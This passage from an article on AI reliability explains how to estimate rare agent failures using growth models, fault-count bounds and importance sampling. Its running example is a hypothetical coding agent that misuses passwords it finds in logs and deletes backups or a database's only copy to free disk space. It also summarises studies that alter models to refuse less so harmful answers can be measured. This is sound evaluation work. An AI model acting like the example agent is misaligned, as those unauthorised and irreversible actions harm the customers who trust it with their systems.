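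The counts of repeated failures give some evidence that the faults are not equally common. One kind appeared six times in the test. If all 87 faults were equally common, the chance of any of them appearing that often would be less than 1%, while with α = 0.1 it is about 21%. This is a reason to reject the first column, but it hardly helps in choosing between the other two.

A growth curve that fits the observed failures well can still predict later ones poorly. In *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models*, Huynh (2026) fitted a curve to 14 days of an IBM program's failures. The curve bent steadily upwards over those 14 days, but when Huynh extended it to 21 days, it changed direction just after day 14, where it had no data. Huynh also tested a procedure for inferring how many such changes the true failure process has. In one group of 200 simulated histories, the procedure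 gave a single definite answer 22 times, and 11 of those answers were wrong.

### Adams's data

Adams's 1984 study of IBM software is the standard evidence that faults differ greatly in how often they cause failures. About a third of the faults almost never caused a failure, while around 2% caused most of the failures that customers saw. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive repairs came from removing a small number of common faults early in a product's life. For most faults found after that, the typical customer would do better to wait until the fault caused trouble, because a repair can introduce new faults.

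Adams fitted a power law to these data. Bishop and Bloomfield cite later work by Mullen, who found that a log-normal distribution fitted better. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithms of the fault rates follow a bell curve. Its standard deviation, σ, measures how unequal the fault rates are. Mullen's estimates of σ for five IBM products and two versions of the Stratus operating system ranged from 2.6 to 3.5. With σ = 3, about two thirds of the faults have rates within a factor of 20 of the median. The 2% of faults with the highest rates then cause 83% of the failures, and the third with the lowest rates cause about 0.03%.

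At first, a few common faults account for most failures in software like this, and the long tail is what remains after engineers repair those faults. A developer who has fixed an agent's obvious problems should therefore expect the remaining failures to be of many kinds, and each new repair to reduce the failure rate less than the early ones did.

Bishop and Bloomfield suggest why the faults in a conventional program cause failures at such different rates. To reach a given piece of code, a program has to take a particular path through many branches, so the chance of running that code is a product of many probabilities. Products of many varying factors tend towards a log-normal distribution. They measured the failure rates of 28 known faults in a 10,000-line program written for the European Space Agency, and the distribution was close to their prediction. A language model has no such branches,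 but an agent's failure may also need several conditions to coincide, such as an ambiguous instruction, a readable password and a missing backup. A similar spread is therefore plausible, though nobody seems to have measured it.

### A bound that needs only the number of faults

Bishop and Bloomfield's worst-case bound avoids having to choose a curve. It uses the average contribution of one fault after use t,

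λe^(−λt).

A very common fault contributes little because engineers have almost certainly found it, and a very rare one contributes little because it hardly ever causes a failure. The contribution is largest in between. Setting its derivative with respect to λ, which is (1 − λt)e^(−λt), to zero gives λ = 1/t, where the contribution is 1/(e·t). No fault can contribute more than this on average, so for N faults

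failure rate after use t ≤ N / (e·t).

If the coding agent started with 100 faults and the company repaired each one when it first appeared, the expected failure rate after a million runs would be at most 100 / (2.718 × 1,000,000), or 3.7 in 100,000. At that rate, the agent would fail about 370 times over the coming year, compared with the 300 failures implied by the missing mass. Bishop and Bloomfield's companion paper, *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, extends the bound to the chance of getting through further use without a failure. The coding agent would have at least a 69% chance of getting through its next 10,000 runs without one.

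The two figures are close only because 100 was a convenient guess for the number of faults. Unlike the Good–Turing estimate, the bound ignores the observed failures and depends entirely on the assumed number of faults. For an agent with 10,000 equally rare faults and a total rate of 100 per million, the bound after a million runs would be 3,700 per million, which is too high to be useful. Even with 100 faults, the worst case requires each fault to have a rate of exactly one per million runs. The agent would then have started with a total rate of 100 per million, well above the test's upper limit of 74 per million.

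The bound is useful because the company can calculate it before it has any results and project it as far ahead as it likes. With 100 faults, the bound drops to 3.3 failures per million runs after the test and a year of use. Guaranteeing a rate of 1 in 10 million would take 368 million runs, or about 37 years of the planned work. *The infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical real-time software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) likewise found that growth models do not remove the need for excessive testing when the target is extremely low.

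If the fault rates are log-normal, Bishop and Bloomfield can replace e in the bound with √(2π)·σ, which is 7.5 when σ is 3. The bound for 100 faults after a million runs then falls from 37 to 13 per million. But the interval for the coding agent's missing mass was 18 to 42 per million, so these assumptions probably don't all hold. The agent may well have more than 100 faults. With σ = 3, it would need at least 226 faults to have a missing mass of 30 per million.

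### Growth models on the road

Self-driving cars have a long public record of failures, made while companies kept changing the systems. California required companies to report disengagements, in which a car leaves autonomous mode and a human driver takes over. In the same paper as their conservative Bayesian method, Zhao and colleagues fitted eight growth models to 51 months of reports from Waymo, which updated its software throughout. The reports contained 528 disengagements but gave only monthly totals, so the researchers placed the disengagements at random within each month and checked whether this affected the results.

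After each disengagement, every model predicted the median distance to the next one. Their predictions differed, with Goel–Okumoto among the more optimistic and Littlewood's among the more pessimistic. Earlier research had found that the plausibility of a model's assumptions was a poor guide to its accuracy, so Zhao and colleagues compared each model's past predictions with what had happened next instead of judging its assumptions. They then corrected the model's systematic bias, a step they call recalibration. For example, if the next disengagement had come within a model's predicted median distance only 30% of the time, rather than 50%, recalibration would lengthen its later predictions.

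After recalibration, four of the five models that Zhao and colleagues compared in detail gave similar forecasts. From the 400th disengagement on, all four were more accurate than Goel–Okumoto, which remained too optimistic. The best estimate at the end of the record was a median of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. This forecast is useful to a manager planning test drives, but they warn against using such models to decide whether a car is safe. A disengagement is not a crash, and a forecast based on past versions cannot establish that the latest update is sound. If that update had made the car much worse, the forecast would not change until the next failure.

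An apparent trend may also be due to chance. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) analysed reports from four companies between December 2017 and November 2019, and modelled disengagements per mile as changing by a constant percentage each month. Waymo's rate seemed to fall by about 2% a month. But its monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent random events would, and allowing for this made the trend compatible with anything from a 5% monthly fall to a 1% monthly rise, which over two years would be a 72% fall or a 28% rise. Cruise's rate fell by 7% a month and Pony AI's by about 14%, and both trends remained clear.

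The US National Research Council was more sceptical in *Software Reliability Growth* (2015). It judged that growth models have "at best, limited use" for predicting the reliability of defence software in development, mainly because repairs sometimes add faults, which can lower reliability. It added that the same software fails at different rates in different uses, and that a program that passes all its tests provides no failures to fit a model to. The Council preferred predictions based on measurable features of the code, such as how much of it had recently changed. This is hard to do for a language model, since retraining can change every parameter at once.

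Zhao and colleagues' results don't really conflict with this, because they had hundreds of failures, checked every forecast against the next event, and predicted only a short distance ahead. The Council's criticism applies to a company that has a few dozen failures and wants to know next year's rate.

### What retraining does to the assumptions

Growth models and the N/(e·t) bound assume that repairs work and add no faults, that the mix of work stays the same, and that the system has a definite number of faults. These assumptions are much more reasonable for the ordinary software around an agent than for the model inside it.

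*Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) describes a system that stores an agent's memory between sessions using hooks, small programs that run automatically at set points. Between 2 July and 30 August 2026, the hooks ran 78,933 times and failed 85 times. The failures fell into four families. Twenty came on the first day, when the system could not read certain text characters. Another 34 came from database problems in the first five days. The remaining 31 came from faults in capturing conversations and from control characters in the text. The last recorded failure was on 10 August. The classical models describe this pattern, although the record covers only the kinds of failure that the system was built to detect.

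Repairs to the model itself are less certain to work. Suppose the company retrains the agent after it misuses a password. The agent may stop misusing passwords in all tasks, or only in tasks that resemble the training examples, as seems to have happened with Waymo's cars and school buses. If half of the 40 repairs failed and the known kinds account for 30 failures per million, the rate after the repairs would be about 45 per million instead of 30.

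Ordinary testing would take a long time to reveal a failed repair. A kind of failure that occurs once in a million runs has a 37% chance of not recurring in the next million, even if the repair did nothing. To find out sooner, the company would have to recreate the circumstances of the original failure and vary them. Passing a few reruns of the same prompt is also weak evidence that the repair worked, because many prompts that passed Broadwater and Broadwater's small test failed in their larger one.

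New faults are a more serious problem for the forecast. In Yim's study, seven years of outages at machine-learning services with billions of users did not fit the simple growth curves well. Yim's explanation is that developers continually updated the services, adding faults as well as removing them, so there was never a fixed number of faults to remove. Yim classed only about 3% of the outages as machine-learning problems, but the same argument applies to agents. If each fault that comes to light causes one failure before someone repairs it, the failure rate will eventually match the rate at which developers add such faults. A company that adds 100 of them every three months will eventually see about 400 failures a year, however diligently it repairs them.

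Replacing the model also resets t in the bound. If the company adopts a new model every three months, each version completes 2.5 million runs. Even if every version started with only 100 faults and every repair worked, the bound on its last day of use would be 15 failures per million runs. Ten years of experience with earlier versions would not lower it. The actual failure rate is probably lower, because successive models resemble each other and many repairs carry over, but the company can't lower the bound on that basis unless it can show which faults have gone.

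The third assumption fails when customers bring different work. Only runs that could have triggered a fault count as tests of it. Suppose 10 of the 100 faults can appear only in data administration, which accounted for 1,000 test runs. For those ten, t is 1,000, and the bound is 3,700 failures per million runs of data administration. This adds 3.7 per million to the overall rate if data administration is 0.1% of all runs, and 37 per million if it grows to 1%. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) recommends recording what has changed before reusing earlier evidence about a language model, and re-estimating its reliability after every change.

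The assumption that faults can be counted is the hardest to defend. Engineers can estimate the number of faults in a conventional program from its length, because the two grow roughly in proportion. Language models have no comparable rule, and a learned tendency to remove obstacles could count as one fault or as hundreds. The number of kinds of failure can't be used instead, because it depends on how reviewers group the failures.

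The faults that users meet can also change while their number stays about the same. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) compares problems that users reported with successive versions of open models. For the original Qwen there were 245 reports, of which 60% concerned crashes. For Qwen2.5 there were 247, but the share concerning incorrect behaviour had risen from 21% to 40%. A growth curve fitted to the totals would show no change at all, although users were having rather different problems. (The study does not give the number of users, so the reports are not failure rates.)

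### Attempts on language models and agents

Nobody seems to have fitted a growth model to a long record of a language-model agent's failures and repairs in real use. Pan and colleagues argue that existing methods would work on agents if retraining, policy changes and tighter permissions were counted as repairs, but that the data do not exist. Public incident collections rarely record how much the agents were used, and most controlled experiments rely on simulated tasks or inserted faults. A usable record would list each failure along with the number of runs or tool calls, the versions of the model and tools, and the repair that followed.

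In the closest published case that Pan and colleagues describe, Faddi and colleagues attacked an image classifier with altered pictures, retrained it, and fitted growth models to the number of misclassifications. The models fit better when they included the mix of attacks and the training settings, but the classifier's accuracy fell and recovered during retraining instead of rising steadily. Growth models that include such factors are more flexible than the classical ones, but the version described in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) still includes a fixed total number of failures that unlimited testing would reveal.

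*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) connects the Goel–Okumoto formula to language-model agents by modeling a single run as a series of random steps between states, such as planning or reading a tool's output, until the run succeeds or fails. When failures are rare, the model approaches the Goel–Okumoto formula. The model describes an agent that stays the same, so it offers no evidence that an agent's failure rate falls as people repair it.

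### Tracking growth across versions

A company can study improvement without assuming a fixed set of faults by measuring each version's failure rate on the same mix of work and looking for a trend, as Pan and colleagues did with miles driven. The calculation uses only the total rate, so it does not matter whether a new version repaired old faults, gained new ones or did both.

*ProbeLLM* (2026) tracks OpenAI's models using an automated search for questions they get wrong. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, the average error rate fell from 75% to 29%, and the number of distinct clusters of failures fell from 16 to 5. For Mistral's models, the error rate fell from 81% to 57%. The questions came from a search for weaknesses, so these percentages are not failure rates in ordinary use. Progress on agents' reliability may be slower, since *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that many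 measures of it had improved only marginally between model releases.

For the coding agent, comparing two versions would reveal only large changes. If the next version had 45 failures in a million runs instead of 60, the difference could easily be chance. It would need about 40 or fewer to be clearly better. A longer series can reveal smaller changes. Suppose four successive versions had 60, 48, 38 and 31 failures in a million runs each, a fall of about 20% per version. The 95% interval for the average fall would be roughly 9% to 30%. If the counts had twice the variance expected of independent events, as Waymo's did, the interval would widen to between 3% and 34%, which would still indicate improvement.

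Extrapolating the trend gives about 25 failures per million for the fifth version. The company should treat this as a starting estimate and still test the new version, since retraining could break the trend without warning. Zhao and colleagues similarly suggest using growth models to form prior beliefs about the current version, which new test results can correct.

The company can learn much less from the trend about irreversible losses, because every version so far might have had none. It could assume that these losses fall in proportion to unauthorised actions, but each unauthorised action by a new version might do more damage, particularly if customers trust that version with more important systems. To check this assumption, the company would need to know how often unauthorised actions lead to irreversible losses, and 60 unauthorised actions with no such losses are consistent with a probability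 anywhere from zero to about 5%.

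## Importance sampling and the danger of an uncovered failure mode

If a test produces no irreversible losses, the company has none to count, and waiting for one could take millions of runs. Importance sampling avoids this wait. The tester changes either the tasks or the agent to make failures common, then corrects the count for how much more common they became.

The simpler version of importance sampling changes the mix of tasks. Data administration made up 0.1% of the company's million test runs but produced 41 of the 60 unauthorised actions. If the company had done only 10,000 runs, half of them data administration, it would have expected about 205 failures from that half. Data administration would have been 500 times as common in the test as in real use, so each of those failures should count as 1/500. That gives 205 / 500 / 10,000, or 41 per million, with about half the margin of error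 of the million-run test. But the other 5,000 runs, spread over routine edits and infrastructure, would probably have shown no failures. The company would then have reported 41 failures per million for all its work, when the larger test found 60.

A small, targeted test can therefore measure part of the failure rate precisely and miss the rest. The same can happen when the tester alters the agent, but then the omission is much harder to notice.

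### Deriving the estimate

Let p(y) be the probability that the agent produces a particular run y, and let Φ(y) be 1 if that run is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The failure rate is the sum of p(y)Φ(y) over all possible runs. Now let q(y) be the probability that an altered agent, the proposal, produces the same run. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(y) changes nothing:

failure rate = Σ q(y) · [p(y) / q(y)] · Φ(y).

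The right-hand side is an average over runs drawn from the proposal. So the tester draws N runs from the proposal, gives each failure the weight w = p(y)/q(y), adds up the weights and divides by N:

estimate = (1/N) Σ w(yᵢ) · Φ(yᵢ).

This estimate is correct on average for any proposal that can produce every failure the agent can produce.

Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 ordinary runs, and a proposal distribution produces it in half of its runs, raising the probability of every version of the failure by the same factor. Each failure then has a weight of (1/100,000) / (1/2), or 1/50,000. A thousand draws from the proposal yield about 500 failures, so the estimated failure rate is (500 / 50,000) / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000, with a relative standard error of about 3%. Ordinary testing would need about 1,000 failures for the same precision, which would take about 100 million runs.

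### The ideal proposal and effective sample size

The best possible proposal produces only failures, and produces them in the same proportions as the original agent. If μ is the failure rate, this proposal is

q*(y) = p(y)Φ(y) / μ.

Every draw from the ideal proposal distribution is a failure with a weight of exactly μ, the true failure rate, so one draw would give the right answer. Nobody can build this distribution, because that would require knowing μ and which runs fail.

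Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula for how far an imperfect proposal falls short:

variance of the estimate = (μ² / N) · [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

Here r is the share of the proposal's runs that fail. D, the chi-square divergence, measures how much the proposal distorts the proportions of different failures. In the example above, r was 1/2 and D was zero. A tester can measure r by counting failures, but D is much harder because it depends on failures that the proposal may hardly ever produce.

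The usual check on the weights is the effective sample size,

(Σw)² / Σw²,

which is roughly the number of equally weighted runs that would be as informative. If 500 failures all have the same weight, it is 500. If one of them has 100 times the weight of each of the others, it drops to 34, which warns the tester that a single run largely determines the estimate. A high value is less reassuring, since the formula includes only the runs that the tester happened to draw.

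### A failure mode that the proposal misses

Suppose the coding agent can fail in two ways. It may use a password it found in a log file, or it may delete a backup to free disk space. Each failure has a probability of 1 in 100,000 per run, so the total failure rate is 2 in 100,000. The tester alters the agent until it misuses passwords in half of its runs, but the change also happens to make backup deletion rarer.

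| | Password misuse | Backup deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the original agent | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Probability under the proposal | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 million |
| Weight of one failure | 0.00002 | 100 |
| Expected number in 1,000 draws | 500 | 0.0001 |

In 9,999 tests out of 10,000, the tester sees no backup deletions and reports a rate of about 1 in 100,000, half the true rate. The reported standard error is 3%, so the true rate is more than 30 standard errors above the estimate. The effective sample size is as high as it can be, because all 500 or so failures have the same weight.

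The estimate is still correct on average because rare, enormous overestimates exactly balance the many underestimates. In the one test out of 10,000 that includes a backup deletion, that deletion's weight of 100 raises the estimate to 10%, which is 5,000 times the true rate. A company that runs the test only once will almost certainly get an underestimate.

Another common check is whether the weights of all the runs, including clean ones, average 1. It also fails to detect the missing backup deletions, because their absence lowers the expected average by only 1 in 100,000, while chance moves it by about 3% in a test of this size.

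Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove a general version of this result for a quantity that follows a bell curve. The system fails if the quantity is far above or far below its mean, and the tester shifts the whole curve towards the upper failure zone. For example, failures might occur more than 4 standard deviations above the mean or more than 3.6 below it. The lower zone is more likely, with a probability of 16 in 100,000 against 3 in 100,000 for the upper zone. A proposal centred on 4 reaches the lower zone about once in 70 trillion draws, so the tester would report about a sixth of the true rate. Arief and colleagues show that the measured error would look acceptable with high probability.

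Searching for a better proposal can make the omission worse. Yang and colleagues point out that each round of training makes the failures already found more likely to be sampled, which can make the others even rarer and so harder to find.

With a long tail, the proposal may miss most of the failure rate. The agent described earlier has 10,000 equally rare modes and a total failure rate of 100 per million runs. A tester who finds 100 of the modes and builds a perfect proposal for them will report 1 failure per million, with a tiny standard error. A plain test of a million runs would have come close to the right total. For the company's own agent, a proposal that raised the probability of only the 40 known kinds of unauthorised action would give an estimate of about 30 per million, because the missing mass accounts for the other 30. The company could catch this error by comparing the estimate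 with the result of its plain test. It can't do this for irreversible losses, which are the failures it most needs importance sampling for.

Missing a mode does not always matter. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) argues that the usual standards are too strict when the missed failures are much less likely than the ones the proposal covers. If backup deletion had a true probability of 1 in 100 million, leaving it out would change the total by only 0.1%. But if backup deletion had a weight of 100, it would give the estimate a theoretical standard error about three times the failure rate, even though almost every test would come out close to the truth. This objection is fair when a system has a few main ways to fail, but in a long tail, missed modes that are negligible individually add up to a total that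 matters.

### Mixing in the original agent

Testers often guard against very large weights by taking some of their runs from the original agent. If the share of runs from the original is a, the mixed proposal produces any run y with probability at least a · p(y), so no weight can exceed 1/a. With a tenth of the runs from the original, no weight can exceed 10.

In the example with two modes, this raises the probability of a backup deletion from 1 in 10 million to about 1.1 in a million per draw and lowers its weight from 100 to about 9, so the worst overestimates become much smaller. But a thousand draws will still miss backup deletion 99.9% of the time, and the tester will then report half the true rate.

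The reason is that about 100 of the 1,000 draws come from the original agent, and only those have a reasonable chance of showing something the altered agent avoids. If a mode never appears under the alteration and doesn't turn up in the other runs either, the tester can bound its probability at

3 / (aN),

which is 3% here. That is the zero-failure bound for 100 ordinary runs. For modes that nobody has found, the mixed test is worth no more than the ordinary test inside it.

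### Learning from weaker agents

DeepMind researchers applied importance sampling to learned agents before language-model agents existed. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested agents that drove a simulated car and agents that kept a simulated human body upright. They kept the agents fixed and varied the starting conditions, such as the shape of the track or the position of the body's joints.

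To choose those conditions, Uesato and colleagues needed to predict which ones were dangerous, but the finished agents failed too rarely to provide examples. A typical humanoid agent, trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes, fell once in 110,000 episodes. They therefore trained their predictor on earlier versions of the same agent, which fell much more often. They assumed that weak and strong versions fail in related ways, but acknowledge that the method is not enough if the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones.

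The predictor found failures with far fewer episodes than random testing. In the median case it needed 33 episodes to find a humanoid fall, about 3,100 times fewer, and 5 to find a driving crash, 198 times fewer. The gains in estimating the failure rate were much smaller, because an estimate has to cover all the failures in roughly the right proportions, while a search can stop at the first one. To get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, importance sampling took 15,000 humanoid episodes instead of 510,000, which is 34 times fewer, and 750 driving episodes instead of 11,000.

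Uesato and colleagues took these results as evidence of good coverage, since badly undersampled failures would produce very large weights. But as the backup example shows, those weights may appear too rarely for a tester to see them. The estimates also agreed with separate plain tests of 5 million driving episodes and 20 million humanoid episodes, which is better evidence. That agreement is convincing for these two agents, but a tester who could run that many plain tests would not need importance sampling.

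They also suggested running a plain test alongside the targeted one and using the plain test's result if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, and it would catch any failure mode that the targeted test missed but that was common enough to appear in the plain test.

The method was also useful for choosing between agents. Of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, 36 never fell in the plain test, so that test could not rank those 36. The version chosen using importance sampling was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using the plain test. Missing a failure mode probably matters less for ranking than for estimation, because if the mode affects every version about equally, the order stays the same.

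### Harmful answers to a single prompt

A tester can hold a language model's prompt fixed and measure how often the model's random sampling leads to a bad answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, using five open models up to the size of Microsoft's Phi-4 and 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark. None of the requests used a trick to get around the models' training.

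Checking only each model's most likely answer missed most of the requests that could produce a harmful one. Llama 3.1 8B complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its most likely answer, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling. For Olmo 3 7B, the corresponding figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

The proposal was a version of the same model, altered internally to refuse less often. Angell and colleagues also mixed in the original model, or handed over to it after the first few tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time). They chose the strength of the alteration and the amount of mixing using a tenth of the requests, then used those settings for every request. Their estimates generally agreed with brute-force estimates but took 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, they could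 estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in answers to harmless questions, and it helped most where the behaviour was rarest.

The brute-force check covers moderately rare harmful answers but provides little information about the rarest ones, where a proposal is most likely to have missed a failure mode. A harmful answer with a probability of 1 in 100,000 has only a 10% chance of appearing in 10,000 samples, and when it does appear, the brute-force estimate is at least ten times too high. Angell and colleagues excluded requests from the comparison if their samples contained no harmful answers.

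Another model then reworded 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the target. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The high estimates are easy to confirm by plain sampling, which did produce harmful answers to many more requests in their riskiest wording. But 5 in a trillion is too small to confirm this way. That estimate may be right, or it may be too low because the altered model was steered away from the original model's most likely route to a harmful answer.

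Rewording a prompt also shows how much an estimate for a single prompt leaves out. The estimate gives f(x) for one task x in the failure-rate formula, and the tester still has to average f(x) over the tasks users request. Angell and colleagues suggest building a model of ordinary users to do this. They also use their estimates to forecast the highest probability of failure among unseen requests.

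They blended the two models' probabilities at every token, which gives weaker protection than choosing between the models once per answer. With an equal blend, no token can have a weight above 2, but the weights multiply, so the limit for a 100-token answer is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Switching to the original model early helps more, because every token after the switch has a weight of exactly 1.

Importance sampling is also unusually sensitive to false alarms. In the password example, a real failure has a weight of 0.00002, but a clean run has a weight of about 2. If the grader wrongly marks one clean run as a failure, the estimate from 1,000 draws rises to about 0.2%, roughly 200 times the rate of password misuse. A tester should therefore read every heavily weighted failure before accepting the result.

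### Events as rare as one in a billion

Yang and colleagues studied much rarer events. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, retrains a copy of the model until the chosen event becomes common, while a penalty keeps the copy close to the original. The training needs a score that rises as the event becomes more likely, but it needs no examples of the event. They adjusted the penalty during training according to the effective sample size.

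They tested it on 319 events with GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and Gemma 2, which has about 2.6 billion. Most events were simple, such as a particular token appearing somewhere in an output of 10 to 50 tokens, which let the researchers check their answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each step, so they could add up the target token's probabilities across ordinary outputs even if the model never chose it. This gave reliable reference values down to about 1 in a billion.

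For GPT-2 events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method needed about 1,100 samples of 50 tokens to estimate the probability to within a factor of ten 95% of the time. Plain sampling would have needed about 92 million. Including the time to train the altered copy, the method took about 37 minutes of computing instead of 25 days. The average reduction in computing was more than 800-fold at every output length and accuracy level the researchers plotted for these events. For common events, the training took more computing than it saved, and estimating the probability of one 1-in-390 event took about 60 times as much computing as plain sampling would have.

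The gains shrank when an event could happen in more ways. Yang and colleagues tested the method on ten events that required three particular words. When the words had to appear in a fixed order, the method needed up to 2,090 times fewer samples than plain sampling. When the words could appear in any order, the largest saving was 196-fold, or 11-fold after counting all the computation. Three words have only six possible orders, so an agent that can lose data in hundreds of ways would be a much harder case, though the experiment doesn't show how much harder.

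They also trained a copy to produce one word and then used it to estimate the probability of broader events that other words could also satisfy. The error grew as they added alternatives, because the copy had not been trained to produce them. This is a mild version of the missed backup deletion. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) note in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that a similar problem arises when an assessor changes the definition of failure after building the proposal. The method they describe samples only from the original model.

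The choice of error measure can hide underestimates. For one of the rarest events, the estimates were scattered and mostly too low, yet the method showed its largest improvement over plain sampling there when judged by mean squared error. An estimate of zero has a relative squared error of 1, while an estimate 100 times the true value has one of 9,801. Because plain sampling occasionally produces huge overestimates of very rare events, a method that always returned zero would beat it by this measure. Yang and colleagues therefore measured error in orders of magnitude and counted an estimate of zero as an infinite error.

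These are the strongest results so far for language models, and the checks are unusually good. *Iterative Unalignment* also compares its method with the one in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which changes outputs piece by piece. That method found no instances of three test events rarer than 1 in 100,000. But the events are words in short outputs from small models. Yang and colleagues say they lack realistic failures with known true probabilities, and it is hard to see how anyone could obtain them for the rarest cases.

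### Long runs

A run's weight is the product of the weights of all its tokens,

w = Π p(token | everything before it) / q(token | everything before it),

so small differences between the original and the proposal build up. Suppose the squared weight of each token averages 1.01 under the proposal, and that tokens contribute independently. The effective sample size, as a fraction of the draws, is then 1/1.01ᴸ for a run of L tokens.

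| Tokens the agent writes | Effective share of the draws |
|---|---|
| 50 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 21,000 |
| 20,000 | 1 in 10⁸⁶ |

An agent that writes code and reasons for half an hour could produce 20,000 tokens. To keep the effective share at a half over that length, the excess of 0.01 per token would have to shrink to about 0.000035. A change that small would do little to make failures common unless it came at exactly the right moments. Yang and colleagues found that their method stayed accurate as outputs grew from 10 to 50 tokens, but 50 tokens is only a few sentences.

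The most promising remedy is to alter the agent only where failures are thought to begin. If the company believes that losses begin when the agent encounters a full disk, it can use the altered agent for the next 30 tokens and the original for the rest of the run, so that all the other tokens have a weight of 1. Angell and colleagues' early handover works the same way. However, the tester has to know where failures begin, because any failure that begins elsewhere is as rare as before.

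### Tools and access to probabilities

A tool-using agent reads a lot of text that it didn't write, such as error messages and file listings. If the tester doesn't change the environment, the probability of this text doesn't affect the weights. Given everything that came before, a server is equally likely to return a particular message whichever agent sent the request, so that probability cancels when the tester divides p by q. Angell and colleagues give the corresponding formula for conversations with a simulated user, in which only the model's own replies contribute to the weight.

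The environment's randomness still limits what an altered agent can reveal. Suppose a loss requires the agent to delete a customer's files, which it does in 1 run out of 10,000, and also requires the backup to be broken, which is true 1 time in 1,000. The loss rate is 1 in 10 million. A proposal that deletes files in half of its runs produces a loss in only 1 run out of 2,000, so 1,000 runs will probably show none. To go further, the tester has to break the backup deliberately in, say, half of the runs. Each loss then has a weight of

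(1/10,000) / (1/2) × (1/1,000) / (1/2) = 4 in 10 million,

and a quarter of the runs end in a loss, which gives the correct rate. But this calculation needs the true frequency of broken backups. If the company believes it is 1 in 1,000 and it is really 1 in 100, the estimated loss rate will be ten times too low.

Uesato and colleagues showed that the best proposal also depends on randomness outside the tester's control. If a starting condition x occurs naturally with probability p(x) and leads to failure with probability f(x), the best proposal selects it in proportion to p(x)·√f(x) instead of p(x)·f(x). Relative to its natural frequency, a condition that fails 1% of the time should be sampled a tenth as often as one that always fails, rather than a hundredth as often. Such conditions need more runs because the outcome of each run is uncertain.

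Computing the weights also requires the probabilities that the original and altered agents each assign to every token in the run, including any hidden reasoning. A developer has these numbers for its own models. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't obtain them all, and it can't retrain the model or change its internal activity. It can still use importance sampling on tasks and simulated environments, where the weights depend only on frequencies that the company knows or can measure.

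### Searching first and certifying afterwards

One way to reduce the risk of missing a failure mode is to search thoroughly for failures before estimating their rate. DNV, which certifies the safety of ships and industrial systems, describes this approach for vehicles and drones in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. It divides the work into finding, targeting and certifying. Testers first fit a statistical model of the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, choosing each new test near where the model is most uncertain. They then draw most of their runs from the dangerous region and the rest from normal operation. Finally, they reweight the results and calculate an upper bound on the failure rate at a chosen confidence level, such as 99.9%.

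The mathematics comes from *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026), which adapts a standard inequality to weighted results. DNV reports that this gave tighter bounds than plain sampling in two simulations, one of a car braking behind another and one of a drone that must stay within a range of heights. DNV adds that any such bound depends on the simulator and the assumed operating conditions.

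Certification is safer than reporting an estimate with its standard error, because the bound allows for heavy weights that the tester didn't see. In the usual form of the inequality, this allowance adds about 9 percentage points to a 95% bound for 1,000 runs with a largest possible weight of 10. A tester can reduce it to almost nothing by proving that every failure lies where the proposal samples heavily, but that proof would also rule out a missed failure mode.

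Arief and colleagues try to supply that proof. They learn a region that contains every failure, even if it also contains many safe cases, and use the region's estimated probability as an upper bound on the failure rate. This works if we know which direction makes each condition worse, and if making a condition worse never turns a failure into a safe outcome. That is roughly true of braking distances but not of text, where one added sentence can make an agent either more or less likely to delete a file.

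For the coding agent, a search can improve the lower end of the estimate much more than the upper end. Suppose red-teamers discover that the agent sometimes deletes the only copy of a database to free disk space, and they use importance sampling to estimate the rate at 2 in 10 million. The company now knows to expect about two such losses a year, which it could not have learned from its million clean runs. Its upper bound for all irreversible losses is still 30 a year, because the search doesn't limit the rate of losses from causes it missed. Repairing the fault would prevent the two expected losses, but the bound would still be 30. To lower the bound, the company would need more ordinary runs or a safeguard such as protected backups.

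## Reaching rare failures through intermediate steps

A rare failure often follows a series of more common events. Before an agent destroys the only copy of a database, it may have run short of disk space, looked for files to remove and chosen the wrong ones. A tester can measure how often runs get from each step to the next, then multiply those fractions to estimate a rate of data loss too low to measure directly.

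### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting divides the route to a failure into levels, each of which a run can reach only through the one before:

P(loss) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(loss | last level).

Suppose there are five levels before the loss, and each of the six steps has a probability of 1/10, so the loss rate is 1 in a million. The tester starts 1,000 runs, and about 100 reach level 1. For each of those 100, the tester saves the state, including the files and servers the agent is using, makes ten copies, and lets every copy continue with fresh randomness. About 100 of the copies reach level 2, and the tester repeats the process until some runs end in a loss. The estimate is the product of the six observed fractions.

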